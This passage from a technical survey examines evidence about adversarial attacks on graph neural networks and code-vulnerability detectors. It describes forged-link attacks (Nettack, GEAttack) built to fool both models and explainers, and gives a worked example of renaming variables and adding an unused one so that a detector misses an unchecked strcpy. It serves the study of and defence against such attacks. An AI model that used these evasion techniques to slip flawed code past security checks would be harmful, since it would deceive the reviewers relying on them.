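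Gradients are a faster way to estimate which edges matter, but ordinary gradients are unreliable here. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed the edges around a target one at a time and treated the resulting changes as the true importance of each edge. In their example, most edges hardly mattered, but ordinary gradients gave almost every edge some importance. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradient at several points between "no edge" and "edge", agreed with the edge-removal results after only 20 steps.

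### Papers that share no words

Wu and colleagues also looked for what harmful edges have in common. They measured the similarity of two papers with the Jaccard score, which is the number of listed words that occur in both papers divided by the number that occur in at least one. If two papers each contain 20 listed words and share four of them, their score is 4/36, or about 0.11.

One of their cases is paper 200 in a version of Cora, a paper with three links. Nettack removed its link to paper 1582 (score 0.113) and added links to papers 1762 and 350, which shared no words with it. Any reader can understand the statement "This paper was linked to two papers that share none of its words." A librarian can confirm it from the data without knowing anything about neural networks and, given the titles, could add what the papers are about.

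An odd link did not necessarily cause the error. Wu and colleagues tested whether such links were responsible by deleting every link with a score of zero and retraining the GCN. They did this for 40 targets in each of two citation networks, under four attacks.

| Attack | Targets classified correctly in Cora | After deleting zero-score links | Targets classified correctly in Citeseer | After deleting zero-score links |
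|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (gradient) | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA (gradient) | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA (integrated gradients) | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

Links between papers with no words in common therefore account for most of these errors, but not all, since 40% of Nettack's targets in Cora stayed misclassified. In those cases, the attack may have used links between papers that share a word or two, or the model's confidence in its classification may have been low even before the attack.

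In a further experiment, the model learned a weight for each edge during training, without using the similarity score. It still gave low weights to most of the links with a score of zero. It also correctly classified, with 91.2% confidence, a target that an undefended GCN had misclassified with 99.8% confidence.

Clean networks also contain a few such links, because papers can cite work in another field or describe the same subject in different terms. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that someone forged the link. Deleting these links from the clean networks changed the GCN's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which suggests that its correct predictions rarely depended on them.

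### Shifts in network measures

An attack on links also changes the structure of the network around the target. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) described each node by 17 measures, six of the node itself and 11 of the subgraph within two links of it. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell attacked nodes from clean ones. The forest also ranks the measures by how much each helps to separate the two groups.

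The best four measures were almost as good as all 17. On Cora, a forest that used only these four was right 81.8% of the time for Nettack, 97.0% for the meta-gradient attack and 97.8% for GradArgmax, which here could only delete up to two links. Using all 17 raised each figure by less than one percentage point. The measures also helped identify which of the three attacks had changed a node. Given one node from each of two attacks, the forests ranked them in the right order with a probability of 92% to 98%, depending on the network.

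How much of this a person could use depends on the measure.

| Measure | What it records | What an analyst could report |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | The number of links at the node | The paper had two links and now has five |
| Clustering coefficient | The share of pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other | The papers it is linked to rarely cite one another |
| Betweenness centrality | How many of the network's shortest paths run through the node | The paper now joins two distant parts of the network |
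| Eigenvector centrality | A score in which links to important nodes count for more | Only that the score rose |
| Largest eigenvalue | A number computed from the subgraph's table of edges | Only that the number changed |

Betweenness was the top measure for Nettack on all three citation networks. The reason is clearest for a paper with a single link, which has zero betweenness because no shortest path between two other papers can run through it. One forged link to a remote part of the network can turn the paper into a bridge and raise its betweenness. An editor could understand that description, but would learn more from seeing the two papers that the forged link connects. Domain experts have no name for a shift in the largest eigenvalue, which is a property of the whole graph rather than of any one paper.

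The clearest finding is that GradArgmax's deletions left most of the attacked papers in the three citation networks with no links. A person could read the explanation "The model misclassified this paper after it lost all its citations" and test it by restoring one citation at a time.

These measures describe the edits, not the model's response. Zhu and colleagues compared successfully attacked nodes with clean ones, so a forest may partly have learned to recognise any node that recently gained several links, such as a paper that has become popular. Comparing attacked nodes with nodes that gained the same number of harmless links would show how much of the signal is specific to attacks.

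### Where the attacker's chosen nodes sit

Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) asked in *GOttack* which positions in the network attackers prefer. They considered the 73 positions, called orbits, that a node can occupy in small connected patterns of up to five nodes. They counted how often each node appears in each orbit and labelled the node by its two most frequent orbits.

Several gradient-based attacks repeatedly chose nodes labeled with the same two orbits, 15 and 18. Orbit 15 is the end of a chain of five nodes, and orbit 18 is the end of the long arm of a fork. Nodes that mostly occupy these positions lie on the outskirts of the network, which Alom and colleagues argue makes them useful to an attacker. In a homophilous network, nearby nodes tend to share a class, so a node many steps away probably has a different one.

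Their attack, GOttack, tests this idea by considering only nodes with that label. It achieved the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks and took about 55% as long as the fastest competitor. In the later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, it came fourth of six optimised attacks against a plain GCN on Cora, though the differences were small. Both results support the observation about roles, because the attack ignores all other nodes and loses little or no effectiveness.

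The finding means that forged links tend to lead to obscure papers, several steps from the centre of the network. An editor could recognise such a paper, and a chemist could recognise the end of a chain of atoms, but attacks on molecules may not follow the same pattern.

The analyst also needs to know how common the role is. If half the papers in a sparse network lie on its outskirts, an attacker choosing two papers at random would pick two from the outskirts about a quarter of the time, so two forged links to such papers are weak evidence that the attacker chose them for their role. The role explains the attacker's choice only if the attacker picks such papers much more often than expected by chance. Even then, the role is a proxy, and the analyst has to use the edge-by-edge map to confirm that the particular link changed the prediction.

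### Explanations that need only the attacked graph

Someone who investigates a suspicious prediction may have no clean graph for comparison. *GNNExplainer* was designed for explaining predictions in general and needs only the model and one graph. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph that is enough to produce the prediction. They give each edge a number between 0 and 1, and adjust these numbers to minimise

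−log P( y | A ⊙ σ(M), X )

where y is the class that the model predicted, A is the table of edges, X holds the node features, and σ(M) is the table of numbers that scale each edge. Penalties push the numbers towards 0 or 1 and keep most of them small. The edges with the highest numbers form the explanation. A similar set of numbers can select the features that mattered.

Because the method adjusts all the edges together, it can find edges that are important only in combination. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when another path closes a ring. In tests on molecules, the method picked out rings and groups of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, which a chemist can recognize immediately. In discussion threads on Reddit, it found star shapes, in which many people reply to one.

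Unlike the edge-by-edge map, an explanatory subgraph shows a set of edges that is enough to produce the prediction. In the averaging example, a graph with only one forged edge and neither of the real ones has a mean of (0.2 − 1.0) / 2 = −0.4, so the model still predicts class B. The smallest explanation of the error therefore contains a single forged edge, which could be either of the two. That edge is enough to produce class B when the real neighbours are absent, but it wasn't enough to flip the prediction when they were present. An analyst who treated the subgraph as a full list of causes would miss the other forged edge.

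Researchers usually test explanation methods by planting a known pattern, such as a ring or a grid, in an artificial network and making the labels depend on it. In *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (Sun, Valente and colleagues, 2021), *GNNExplainer* ranked a planted edge above an edge outside the pattern with a probability of 88% to 95%, depending on the pattern. Simple gradients achieved 67% to 91%. These scores are good, but they measure agreement with the planted pattern. A model might have learned to predict the labels from something else, in which case a faithful explanation would get a low score.

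### Forged edges in an explainer's list

*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether *GNNExplainer* could expose an attack. If a forged edge caused the wrong prediction, it should appear near the top of the explanation, where an expert could notice it. The paper suggests applying this to fraud detection, where financial experts would review a small subgraph instead of millions of features.

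The researchers attacked papers by adding links directly to them, up to the number that each already had. The table gives results for Cora.

| Attack | Targets fooled | Forged links that the explainer listed | Listed links that were forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 63% | 55% | 10% |
| Nettack | 100% | 64% | 13% |
| Targeted gradient attack | 100% | 73% | 16% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the explainer can help inspectors. It listed most of the forged links, but about seven of every eight links it listed after a Nettack attack were genuine. The researchers also used a ranking score that reaches 1 if all the forged links come first. They consider the score of about 0.4 quite high for papers with few links. For a single forged link, 0.4 corresponds to fourth or fifth place.

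The explainer also listed 55% of the random links, nearly as large a share as for Nettack, so it may mark links partly because they touch the target. An inspector could have found every forged link without an explainer by listing the target's own links, because these attacks only added links to the target itself. If the attacker had used the whole budget, half of that list would be forged. An explainer would be more valuable against influencer attacks, which change links elsewhere.

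These scores measure where forged links rank in a list, but an expert might still overlook a forged link ranked first or suspect a genuine one. A direct test would show experts explanations of both attacked and clean papers, without labels, and ask them to pick out the forged links. Giving only half of the experts the titles and abstracts would also show how much the text helps.

### Edges between things with names

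Sun, Valente and colleagues built an interactive system, GNNViz, around a human-readable graph. Its nodes are object names, such as "person", "motorcycle" and "wine glass". An edge leads from one object to another if the second appears in more than 40% of the training photographs that contain the first. A model uses this graph to help identify the objects in a new photograph.

The researchers tested the system's three modes on 5,500 photographs. They scored the second and third using mean average precision, which reaches 100% if the model ranks all the correct objects first. The model started at 83.0%.

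| Mode | What the user sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | The ten edges that best keep the prediction as it was | 95.7% agreement with the original predictions |
| Promote | Up to five new edges that would correct an error | Score rises to 90.4% |
| Attack | Up to five new and five deleted edges that would cause an error | Score falls to 25.2% |

One photograph shows a person, a motorcycle and a handbag. The model missed the handbag and detected a car that was not there. In Preserve mode, the strongest edge led from "person" to "motorcycle". Another edge, from "person" to "car", may explain the false detection. In Attack mode, the system added an edge from "wine glass" to "motorcycle" and deleted the one from "handbag" to "person". The model's top prediction then became "wine glass".

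This is the most readable evidence in this section. A viewer can say that someone has told the model to associate wine glasses with motorcycles, and can count photographs to confirm that the association is false. The edges are clear because every node has a familiar name, not because of the method. The same display would be unreadable if the nodes were papers identified only by number.

People may also invent reasons for an edge when its nodes have familiar names. In Promote mode, Sun and colleagues found that adding an edge from "chair" to "handbag" made the model predict the missing handbag. The system chose this edge because it improved the output, so the edge is faithful evidence of what changes the prediction. A viewer might infer that the model has learned that people hang bags on chairs, but this is only a guess, and the photograph's labels do not include a chair.

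### Attacks on the model and its explainer together

Fan and colleagues then built GEAttack, an attack designed to fool both the model and the explainer. It searches for forged links that change the prediction but that the explainer would rate as unimportant. The two aims conflict because a link that causes the error should be important in any good explanation. Giving more weight to fooling the explainer reduced the attack's success rate on Cora from 100% to 95%.

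GEAttack fooled the model on all targets in Cora, Citeseer and ACM, but how well its links were hidden varied between networks. On Cora, the explainer's ranking score was 0.356 for GEAttack and 0.365 for Nettack, which is not designed to hide its links, and the explainer listed slightly more of GEAttack's links (65% against 64%). On ACM, the ranking score fell from 0.469 to 0.244. Fan and colleagues' description of GEAttack as much harder to detect is accurate for ACM and in comparison with the targeted gradient attack, but hardly in comparison with Nettack on Cora.

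An analyst who has the clean graph can find every forged link by comparing it with the attacked graph, even if an attacker has fooled the explainer. Without the clean graph, the analyst can delete the target's links one at a time and rerun the model after each deletion. This measures each link's effect directly, so an attacker can't disguise a link that is essential to the error.

An attacker can, however, add enough links that deleting any single one does not restore the original class. With three forged neighbours at −1.0 in the averaging example, the mean is (1.2 − 3.0) / 6 = −0.3. Deleting one of them gives −0.16, which is still class B, and only deleting two restores class A. The analyst therefore has to try pairs and perhaps larger groups. A paper with ten links has 45 pairs, which a computer can test in moments, but an account with thousands of links has millions.

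### Explanations as a guide for attackers

The same information can help an attacker choose which nodes to target. *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation* (Chanda, Heidari Gheshlaghi and Yahya Soltani, 2023) uses explainers to find the nodes that matter most to a model's predictions and restricts its edits to those nodes. With GNNExplainer and changes to fewer than 5% of the edges, the attack raised a GCN's error rate from 18.8% to 35.5% on Cora and from 28.3% to 51.7% on Citeseer. Random edits to the whole graph did less damage at every mix of additions and deletions tested. With PGExplainer, the error rate on Cora rose only to 27.1%.

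This is a reason to be careful about who receives explanations, but the attack needed full access to the model, which already lets an attacker follow gradients. After adjusting for different starting points, Chanda and colleagues report an error rate of 33.1% on Cora, compared with 31.0% for an earlier attack that used projected gradient descent. The explainer thus added little to what the attacker could get from the weights. The risk is greater if a company shows explanations to customers who can't see the model, which this experiment did not test.

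### Attacks that avoid the known patterns

Attackers can avoid linking papers with no words in common once defenders start looking for such links. The attack in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adds no link between nodes whose Jaccard score is below a chosen threshold, because a defender could easily delete such links. Every forged link would then join papers that share some words, so a defender could not cite a lack of shared words as evidence against it.

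Attackers who inject nodes can also choose their features. *GANI* (2022) compares several attacks on a GCN that first deletes links between dissimilar nodes. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 83.6% without an attack, 81.8% under Nettack and 78.4% under GANI, an injection attack designed to be hard to notice. Deleting these links still limited the damage, but a list of them would explain less of it.

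The edge-by-edge map still works after this change of tactics because it measures how each link affects the prediction and does not depend on what a harmful link looks like. The analyst can no longer give a simple reason why a link is harmful, but can still report that a citation from one paper to another changed the prediction. A person who reads both papers may be able to tell why the link is misleading.

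Avoiding the pattern also has a drawback for the attacker. In the synthetic graphs of Gosch and colleagues, attacks that linked targets to similar-looking nodes of a different class often changed the correct answer before they fooled the model. An analyst who finds only plausible links should therefore consider whether the model was right to change its prediction.

### Graphs where unlike nodes normally link

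In many networks, linked nodes do not resemble each other. In a payment network, a fraudster deals mostly with honest customers, and in a sales network, every link joins a buyer to a seller. In such networks, "This node was linked to one that is very different" describes almost every genuine edge. GNNGuard deleted every edge of the Chameleon network for this reason.

Evidence based on patterns in citation networks, where similar nodes tend to link (homophily), is weaker for graphs where dissimilar nodes link. Fang and colleagues analyze harmful links only in homophilous graphs and warn that their analysis may not extend to others. Alom and colleagues found that the outskirts of a network were still useful to attackers when dissimilar nodes link, but less so.

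An analyst can replace the general rule with a comparison to the target's own history. If a customer has always paid shops in one town, a link to a foreign account is unusual for that customer, even though customers and shops are never alike. The evidence is again a sentence that a domain expert can judge, such as "this customer had never paid anyone abroad before." This comparison requires records of each node's normal behavior, which a bank usually has but a public benchmark rarely includes.

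In molecular graphs, a chemist can name the functional group that the attack altered, and the map can show how much that alteration changed the prediction. Dissimilarity between bonded atoms is not useful evidence of an attack, because different elements commonly bond, as carbon and oxygen do.

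## Human-readable evidence for attacks on source code

Any tool that compares files can list the names and statements an attack has changed in a program, but the list doesn't show which changes altered the prediction. An analyst can find out by applying the edits to the clean program one at a time, as with the forged edges of a graph, and recording the effect of each.

### A vulnerability map for a short function

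The function below is a longer version of `copy_name`. It has the same unchecked copy and then prints a greeting.

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s", buf);
}
```

An attacker who wants a flaw detector to label the function as safe makes three edits:

```c
void greet(char *checked) {
    int max_len = 16;
    char title[16];
    strcpy(title, checked);
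    printf("Hello, %s", title);
}
```

The attacked function still contains the unchecked copy. The attacker renamed `name` to `checked` and `buf` to `title`, and added an unused variable, `max_len`. The analyst applies each edit alone to the clean function, then removes one edit at a time from the attacked function.

The numbers in this table are invented. The detector gives the clean function a 92% probability of being flawed and the attacked one 31%, and it labels any function below 50% as safe.

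| Edit | "Flawed" with only this edit | Fall from 92% | "Flawed" after the attack, without this edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` becomes `checked` | 64% | 28 points | 78% |
| `buf` becomes `title` | 90% | 2 points | 34% |
| Add `max_len` | 81% | 11 points | 61% |

No single edit changes the label. Applied separately, the three edits lower the probability by a total of 41 points, but together they lower it by 61. In the last column, which is more useful here, removing either `checked` or `max_len` from the full attack restores the correct label, while removing `title` does not. So the analyst can report that the detector missed the unchecked copy because of a parameter called `checked` and an unused variable called `max_len`.

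A programmer will probably see a reason for the effect, since both names suggest that somebody has dealt with the length. The effect was measured, but this reason is a guess about the model. The analyst can test it by trying `validated`, which has a similar meaning, and `xq7`, which has none. If these two names lower the probability equally, the name's meaning probably doesn't explain the effect.

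### Why an edit has to stay whole

Unlike a mixture of a clean and an attacked photograph, which is still a photograph, a mixture of two programs may not be a valid program. If the analyst changed `name` to `checked` only in the first line of `greet`, the call to `strcpy` would refer to a variable that no longer exists, and the compiler would reject the function. If the program also had a global variable called `name`, the compiler would accept the change, but the function would copy the wrong text. The map therefore has to treat a renaming as one edit and give every occurrence of the name the same value.

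Separate edits can also depend on each other. If the attacker had also added the line `max_len = max_len + 1;`, removing only the declaration would break the function, so the analyst would have to remove both lines together.

Many models accept code that doesn't compile, so an analyst could still run them on a half-renamed function. But an attacker who has to preserve the program's behaviour could not have submitted that function, and the model might react to the inconsistency instead of the name. Partial renamings are also confusing to read. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers at Facebook found some explanations neither plausible nor particularly useful when they changed only one occurrence of a name. The researchers' software now changes every occurrence, which can make an explanation long if the name occurs often.

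### Checking that a name does nothing

An analyst may claim that a new name in the code changed a detector's answer but has no effect on what the program does. Rerunning the detector without the name tests the first part of the claim, and a compiler can test the second.

The finished program doesn't need the names of local variables, and with optimisation switched on the compiler also discards unused variables. The two versions of `greet` should therefore compile to the same machine code, apart from any debugging information. If they do, they behave identically on every input when built with that compiler, so an input name that is too long does the same damage in both.

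Comparing machine code can confirm that two programs behave the same, but not that they behave differently. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, for example, may change the machine code without changing the behaviour, and the analyst then has to rely on tests or a proof, as described earlier.

No such tool exists for photographs, so when a vulnerability map highlights a surgical gown, a person has to look at the picture to decide whether it still shows an operating room. The gown is also evidence about the scene. Whether a complete program contains a security flaw, however, depends only on what the program does, so code that doesn't affect its behaviour cannot be evidence for or against a flaw.

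If two programs behave identically and a detector labels one flawed and the other safe, an analyst can tell that one label is wrong without knowing which. This doesn't apply when names in the code are legitimate evidence, such as when describing code for people or judging a call to a function whose body is unavailable to the detector.

### Shrinking a program while the verdict holds

An analyst who has only the suspicious version of a program can try to find out how much of it the model needs. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, did this with programs that flaw detectors had correctly flagged. Their software deletes pieces of a program, beginning with large ones, and keeps a shorter version only if it meets three conditions:

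1. The detector still flags it.
2. It compiles, because the detectors learned from valid code and random fragments would be an unfair test.
3. It contains either the original flaw or none, so that the shrinking itself does not introduce a new one.

The software stops when it cannot remove any more tokens. Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it, then checks whether the flaw is still there.

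In one example, a loop copied 11 characters into a space for 10. The detector still flagged the shrunken version, which had a loop but no longer copied anything.

Suneja and colleagues tested a convolutional network, a recurrent network (which reads code as a sequence) and a graph neural network on three collections of programs. The table's last column counts a flaw only if the detector flagged the program and the shrunken version still contained the flaw.

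| Programs | Flaws that the detectors flagged | Flaws that also survived the shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI, generated automatically | 95–100% | 58–63% |
| Juliet, written to test analysis tools | 99–100% | 76–77% |
| Functions from GitHub projects | 55–70% | 46–61% |

On the two artificial collections, the flaws that survived overlapped by 91% to 97% across the three networks, even though the networks work in very different ways. Suneja and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the same quirks of the data.

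These figures depend on Infer, which can make mistakes. Suneja and colleagues note that a perfect checker would make the detectors unnecessary. They also treat the last column as an upper limit, because the software may stop at a version that contains the flaw even if the detector would also flag a shorter version without it.

If shrinking the program removes the flaw, the detector can flag the program without it. The detector may still respond to the flaw, since a program can contain several features that each trigger the verdict.

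The procedure needs a change to explain an attack that hides a flaw. Almost any program can be shortened until it is harmless, so shrinking the attacked `greet` while the detector answers "safe" could leave an empty function. The analyst would have to require that every shorter version still contains the unchecked copy. The software could then delete the greeting but not `max_len`, because without `max_len` the detector would flag the function again. The result is a short program with a real flaw that the detector misses, and a programmer can read it in seconds.

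### The few tokens that decide a prediction

A code fragment can preserve a model's prediction without being the reason for it. In *WheaCha*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) describe a GNN that correctly predicted the name `addItem` from the body of a Java function that adds an item to a list. The statement `log("Add item;")` was enough on its own to produce that prediction, but deleting it from the full function hardly changed the probabilities.

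*WheaCha* therefore looks for a part W of the program P that meets two conditions for a model M:

M(W) = M(P) and M(P without W) ≠ M(P)

The first condition makes W sufficient for the prediction, and the second makes it necessary. The method looks for the part that meets both conditions with the fewest tokens, called the "wheat" as opposed to the chaff. For `addItem`, the wheat was `mItems.add()`.

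The search first tries single statements, then pairs and so on, until it finds a combination that meets both conditions. It then removes or replaces names and expressions inside those statements as long as both conditions still hold. The process took less than 20 seconds per program on average. Wang and colleagues also spent almost three months trying every smaller combination of tokens for 79,208 programs and never found a shorter answer.

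Across four models, including code2vec and CodeBERT, the wheat never exceeded 15 tokens. It consisted only of identifiers in 49% to 78% of programs, depending on the model and the data. For one sorting function, it was only the name `swapped`. It included relations such as data flow between variables in less than 3% of programs, even for the two GNNs that receive these relations as input. This reliance on identifiers helps explain why renaming attacks work, since changing a name that a prediction depends on can change the prediction.

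One objection is that these fragments look nothing like the programs the models learned from, so the models' predictions for them may be meaningless. To test this, Wang and colleagues had 458 students and 84 professional developers check the labels of similar fragments, then added the fragments to the training data and retrained the models. The wheat stayed the same for 93% to 97% of programs, while an older method that looks only for sufficient fragments gave the same answer before and after retraining for 38% to 46%. Suneja and colleagues also tested only for sufficiency, which is enough to show that a detector doesn't need the flaw but is a poor basis for saying what it used instead.

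The researchers then tested whether common explainers could find the wheat. They counted how often the highest-scoring tokens included all of it.

| Explainer | Top 10% of tokens | Top 50% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2–8% | 9–14% |
| SHAP, which approximates Shapley values | 4–6% | 6–16% |
| The model's attention weights | 38–53% | 51–63% |

Integrated gradients did well on a citation network, where they agreed with the effects of removing edges one at a time. This test instead requires an explainer to find a group of tokens that meets two conditions at once. A low score therefore shows that the explainer measures something else, though its results may still be correct.

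Wheat can also leave out part of an attack. In the attacked `greet`, removing either `checked` or `max_len` restores the correct label, so the smallest explanation might contain only one of them.

Wang and colleagues also searched the training data for programs with the same label and similar wheat, since the model may have learned the pattern from them. For an attack, this search could show that most training functions with a parameter called `checked` were safe. In a study with 32 data scientists, participants rated the accuracy of these explanations 4.5 out of 5 but their comfort with using the model only 3.1. Some said that even an accurate explanation isn't much help if the model relies on almost random features of the text.

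### The smallest change that reverses a prediction

Wheat consists of code that is already in the program. Cito and colleagues instead look for a small change that would reverse the prediction, which they call a counterfactual explanation. A change π to a program P qualifies if

1. the model's prediction for π(P) differs from its prediction for P;
2. the true answer for π(P) also differs from that for P;
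3. π(P) looks like code that somebody might write.

An adversarial example meets the first condition but not the second, and it doesn't have to meet the third. To find a counterfactual, the software hides a token and uses a language model to suggest replacements. If none of them reverses the prediction, it hides a second token as well, and so on.

In one example, a model predicted that a code change would slow a program down. Replacing the function call `genHandle` with `genSimple` reversed the prediction, so the engineer knew where to look.

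The software does not have the true answer, so it cannot enforce the second condition. In another example, a model predicted that a change would spread untrusted data, and the explanation pointed to the variable name `content`. If the counterfactual merely renames that variable, the data still flows the same way, so the model must be wrong about one of the two versions. Cito and colleagues found such nonsensical explanations useful because they often indicate that the model's prediction was wrong.

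In the study, three engineers and research scientists at Facebook saw explanations for 30 of the model's predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful and judged correctly in 26 cases whether the model was right. An unreasonable explanation was the strongest signal that the model was wrong. Nobody judged predictions without explanations for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped. One participant warned of confirmation bias, because readers easily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

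A further test used a sample of 30 predictions for which experts had written down their own reasons. For 19 of them, the software found no explanation with five or fewer changed tokens, and the researchers thought longer ones would be practically useless. For the other 11, two of the researchers compared the experts' reasons with the software's five best explanations for each prediction. In 10 of these cases, at least one explanation covered half or more of the code the experts had mentioned.

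This method is well suited to attacked programs. If changing `checked` back to an ordinary name such as `name` reverses the prediction, the analyst has found both the cause of the error and a way to correct it. In 2021, the search took 30 seconds to 10 minutes per code change, which is acceptable for an investigation but slow for checking every program.

### Marked lines and the known faulty lines

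Explainers for flaw detectors usually mark the lines or tokens that contributed most to a verdict. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tested ten of them on seven detectors, using programs with known flaws. They measured three things:

- fidelity, mainly the fall in the detector's probability after hiding the marked parts;
- how much of the code that triggers the flaw the explainer had marked;
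- how much of the code that a repair would change the explainer had marked.

Fidelity and line coverage often diverged. For *GNNExplainer* applied to the detector IVDetect, fidelity was between 74% and 92% on artificial programs, but the marks covered only 7% to 64% of the triggering lines and 18% to 66% of the lines to repair. In a function from the download tool curl, the line `len -= cut` should have been `len -= cut + 1`. A detector correctly flagged the function, but none of the five explainers marked that line.

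Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of flaw detectors. That is reasonable for a programmer who wants to find the flaw, but too strong for vulnerability analysis, where the analyst wants to know what changed the model's output. If a detector relies on a variable name, a faithful explainer should mark the name and miss the faulty line. An explanation with high fidelity and low coverage may then correctly describe a bad detector. A different weakness of fidelity is that hiding tokens to measure it produces strange code, and the detector may react to the strangeness. An analyst with both versions of an attacked program avoids this by swapping one valid edit for another.

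The researchers also hid one to three random tokens or graph nodes at a time. Among the cases where this reversed a verdict, 43% to 90% involved no line connected with the flaw. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how long the functions were. If a tenth of a function is connected with the flaw, hiding a single random token would miss that part 90% of the time anyway.

Cheng and colleagues obtained clearer evidence by testing the detectors on programs with new, correct repairs. In one artificial program, the collection's own repair enlarges a buffer from 50 to 100 characters, while a new repair copies only 50 characters. The detectors had learned what repairs in the collection usually look like, so they recognised only 10% to 32% of the programs with new repairs as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points fewer than with the original repairs.

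A detector can even depend on names that its designers tried to remove. One of the seven, DeepWuKong, replaces every variable name with a numbered placeholder such as `VAR1`, which should make renaming harmless. Yet reordering the numbers in one example made it misclassify both the flawed function and its repaired version. Evidence that points to `VAR2` can be faithful and easy to check, but a programmer can learn from it only that the detector relies on a number that shouldn't matter.

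### What flaw detectors rely on

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) studied the same problem without explainers. It applied 11 kinds of code changes that do not affect whether a function is vulnerable, and measured how six detectors based on language models responded. The table shows the drops in accuracy on a collection of real C functions, where the detectors were right 63% to 69% of the time before the changes.

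| Change | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding white space | Under 1 point on average |
| Renaming the function or its parameters | About 1 point or less |
| Removing comments | About 1 point or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3–10.6 points |
| Adding code from the training data as a comment | 2.1–11.5 points |
| Adding a second function and calling it | 1.8–18.1 points |

A detector can be robust to most new names and still fail on the few that an attacker finds. Risse and Böhme found a small effect from renaming, but they chose names without searching for harmful ones. They also measured the fall in accuracy, which understates the number of new errors because renaming corrects some earlier mistakes. ALERT, which searches for harmful names, fooled a CodeBERT detector on more than half of the functions the detector had classified correctly. An analyst should therefore measure the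 effect of the attacker's actual name and not rely on averages for renaming.

The result for comments is the easiest to turn into evidence. Compilers ignore comments, so if adding one changes a detector's prediction, anyone can confirm that one of the two predictions is wrong.

Training on changed code helped only against the same kind of change, where it restored about two-thirds of the lost performance. When Risse and Böhme trained on one kind of change and tested on another, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average, compared with 2.5 points without the extra training. A developer who finds a weakness with a vulnerability map and removes it through training should therefore draw new maps for other kinds of edits.

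Risse and Böhme also paired 13,100 functions labelled as flawed with their repaired versions. Detectors trained in the usual way averaged 66% accuracy on ordinary test data but only 43% at telling flawed functions from repaired ones, which is worse than guessing. Training on such pairs raised the latter figure to 60%. Some labels were wrong, since a manual check of 100 functions labelled as flawed confirmed only 68, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop to 43%.

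Later studies support the main finding. Cheng and colleagues used new repairs to reveal the same weakness in older types of detectors. Sun, Oprea and Wong found in 2026 that newer language models also miss most flaws after harmless-looking edits. An accurate vulnerability map for such a detector may still leave the analyst with little to repair, because removing one irrelevant clue doesn't enable the detector to recognize the flaw.

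### Where models and programmers look

Many models use attention, which gives each token a weight when the model processes the others. These weights are easy to display over the code, and several studies have compared them with what programmers look at.

*Thinking Like a Developer?* compared the attention of four models with that of skilled programmers. The two were broadly similar, and the models tended to be more accurate when they agreed with the programmers. There were also differences. For example, some models ignored text strings that the programmers considered important. *Follow-up Attention* (2022) recorded the eye movements of 25 developers in 92 sessions as they answered questions about code. The models attended to similar parts of the code but answered less accurately, so attending to the right code does not guarantee a correct answer.

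Agreement between a detector's attention and a programmer's is therefore weak evidence about an attack. In the attacked `greet`, both might concentrate on the call to `strcpy(title, checked)`, the programmer because it is an unchecked copy and the detector because of the word `checked`. A picture of the detector's attention would look reassuring even though the two focused on the call for different reasons.

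Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, studied a different task, in which six language models wrote code from a description. The models consistently focused on different parts of the description than programmers did. In a user study, programmers often preferred attention maps computed by changing the input and recording the effect. The vulnerability map works on the same principle, so this is some evidence that people like such maps, though not that they interpret them correctly.

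Comparisons between a model's attention and human gaze may also become less informative. *EyeLayer* (2026) builds patterns from programmers' eye movements into a language model that summarises code. If designers make a model attend to what people look at, similar attention is weak evidence that the model has learned to read code well. Eye tracking could be more useful for studying the reviewers, for instance to find out whether they look at an attacker's edit.

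### Features inside a model

For photographs, Li and colleagues linked the attacked regions to neurons that responded to things such as wheels. Interpretability researchers look for similar parts in language models, called features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. In a flaw detector, a feature might correspond to an unchecked copy.

The accuracy of the names that researchers give to features is disputed. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey for general readers, recounts how early successes in 2023 gave way to doubt. Different teams mapped the same model and obtained different features, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. More recent work is more encouraging. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes an estimate by Nick Cammarata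 of the interpretability company Goodfire that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. thezvi considers the work important but thinks some reactions to it are exaggerated.

These findings concern general language models, not attacks on flaw detectors, but code offers an unusually good way to test them. A feature that truly represents an unchecked copy should respond equally to both versions of `greet`, which both contain that copy. If it responds only to the clean version, its name is wrong or incomplete, and the attack may have worked by suppressing it. The analyst can then run the detector on the attacked version while holding the feature at its value from the clean version. If the verdict returns to "flawed", at least part of the attack's effect came through that feature.

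### A model's written reasons

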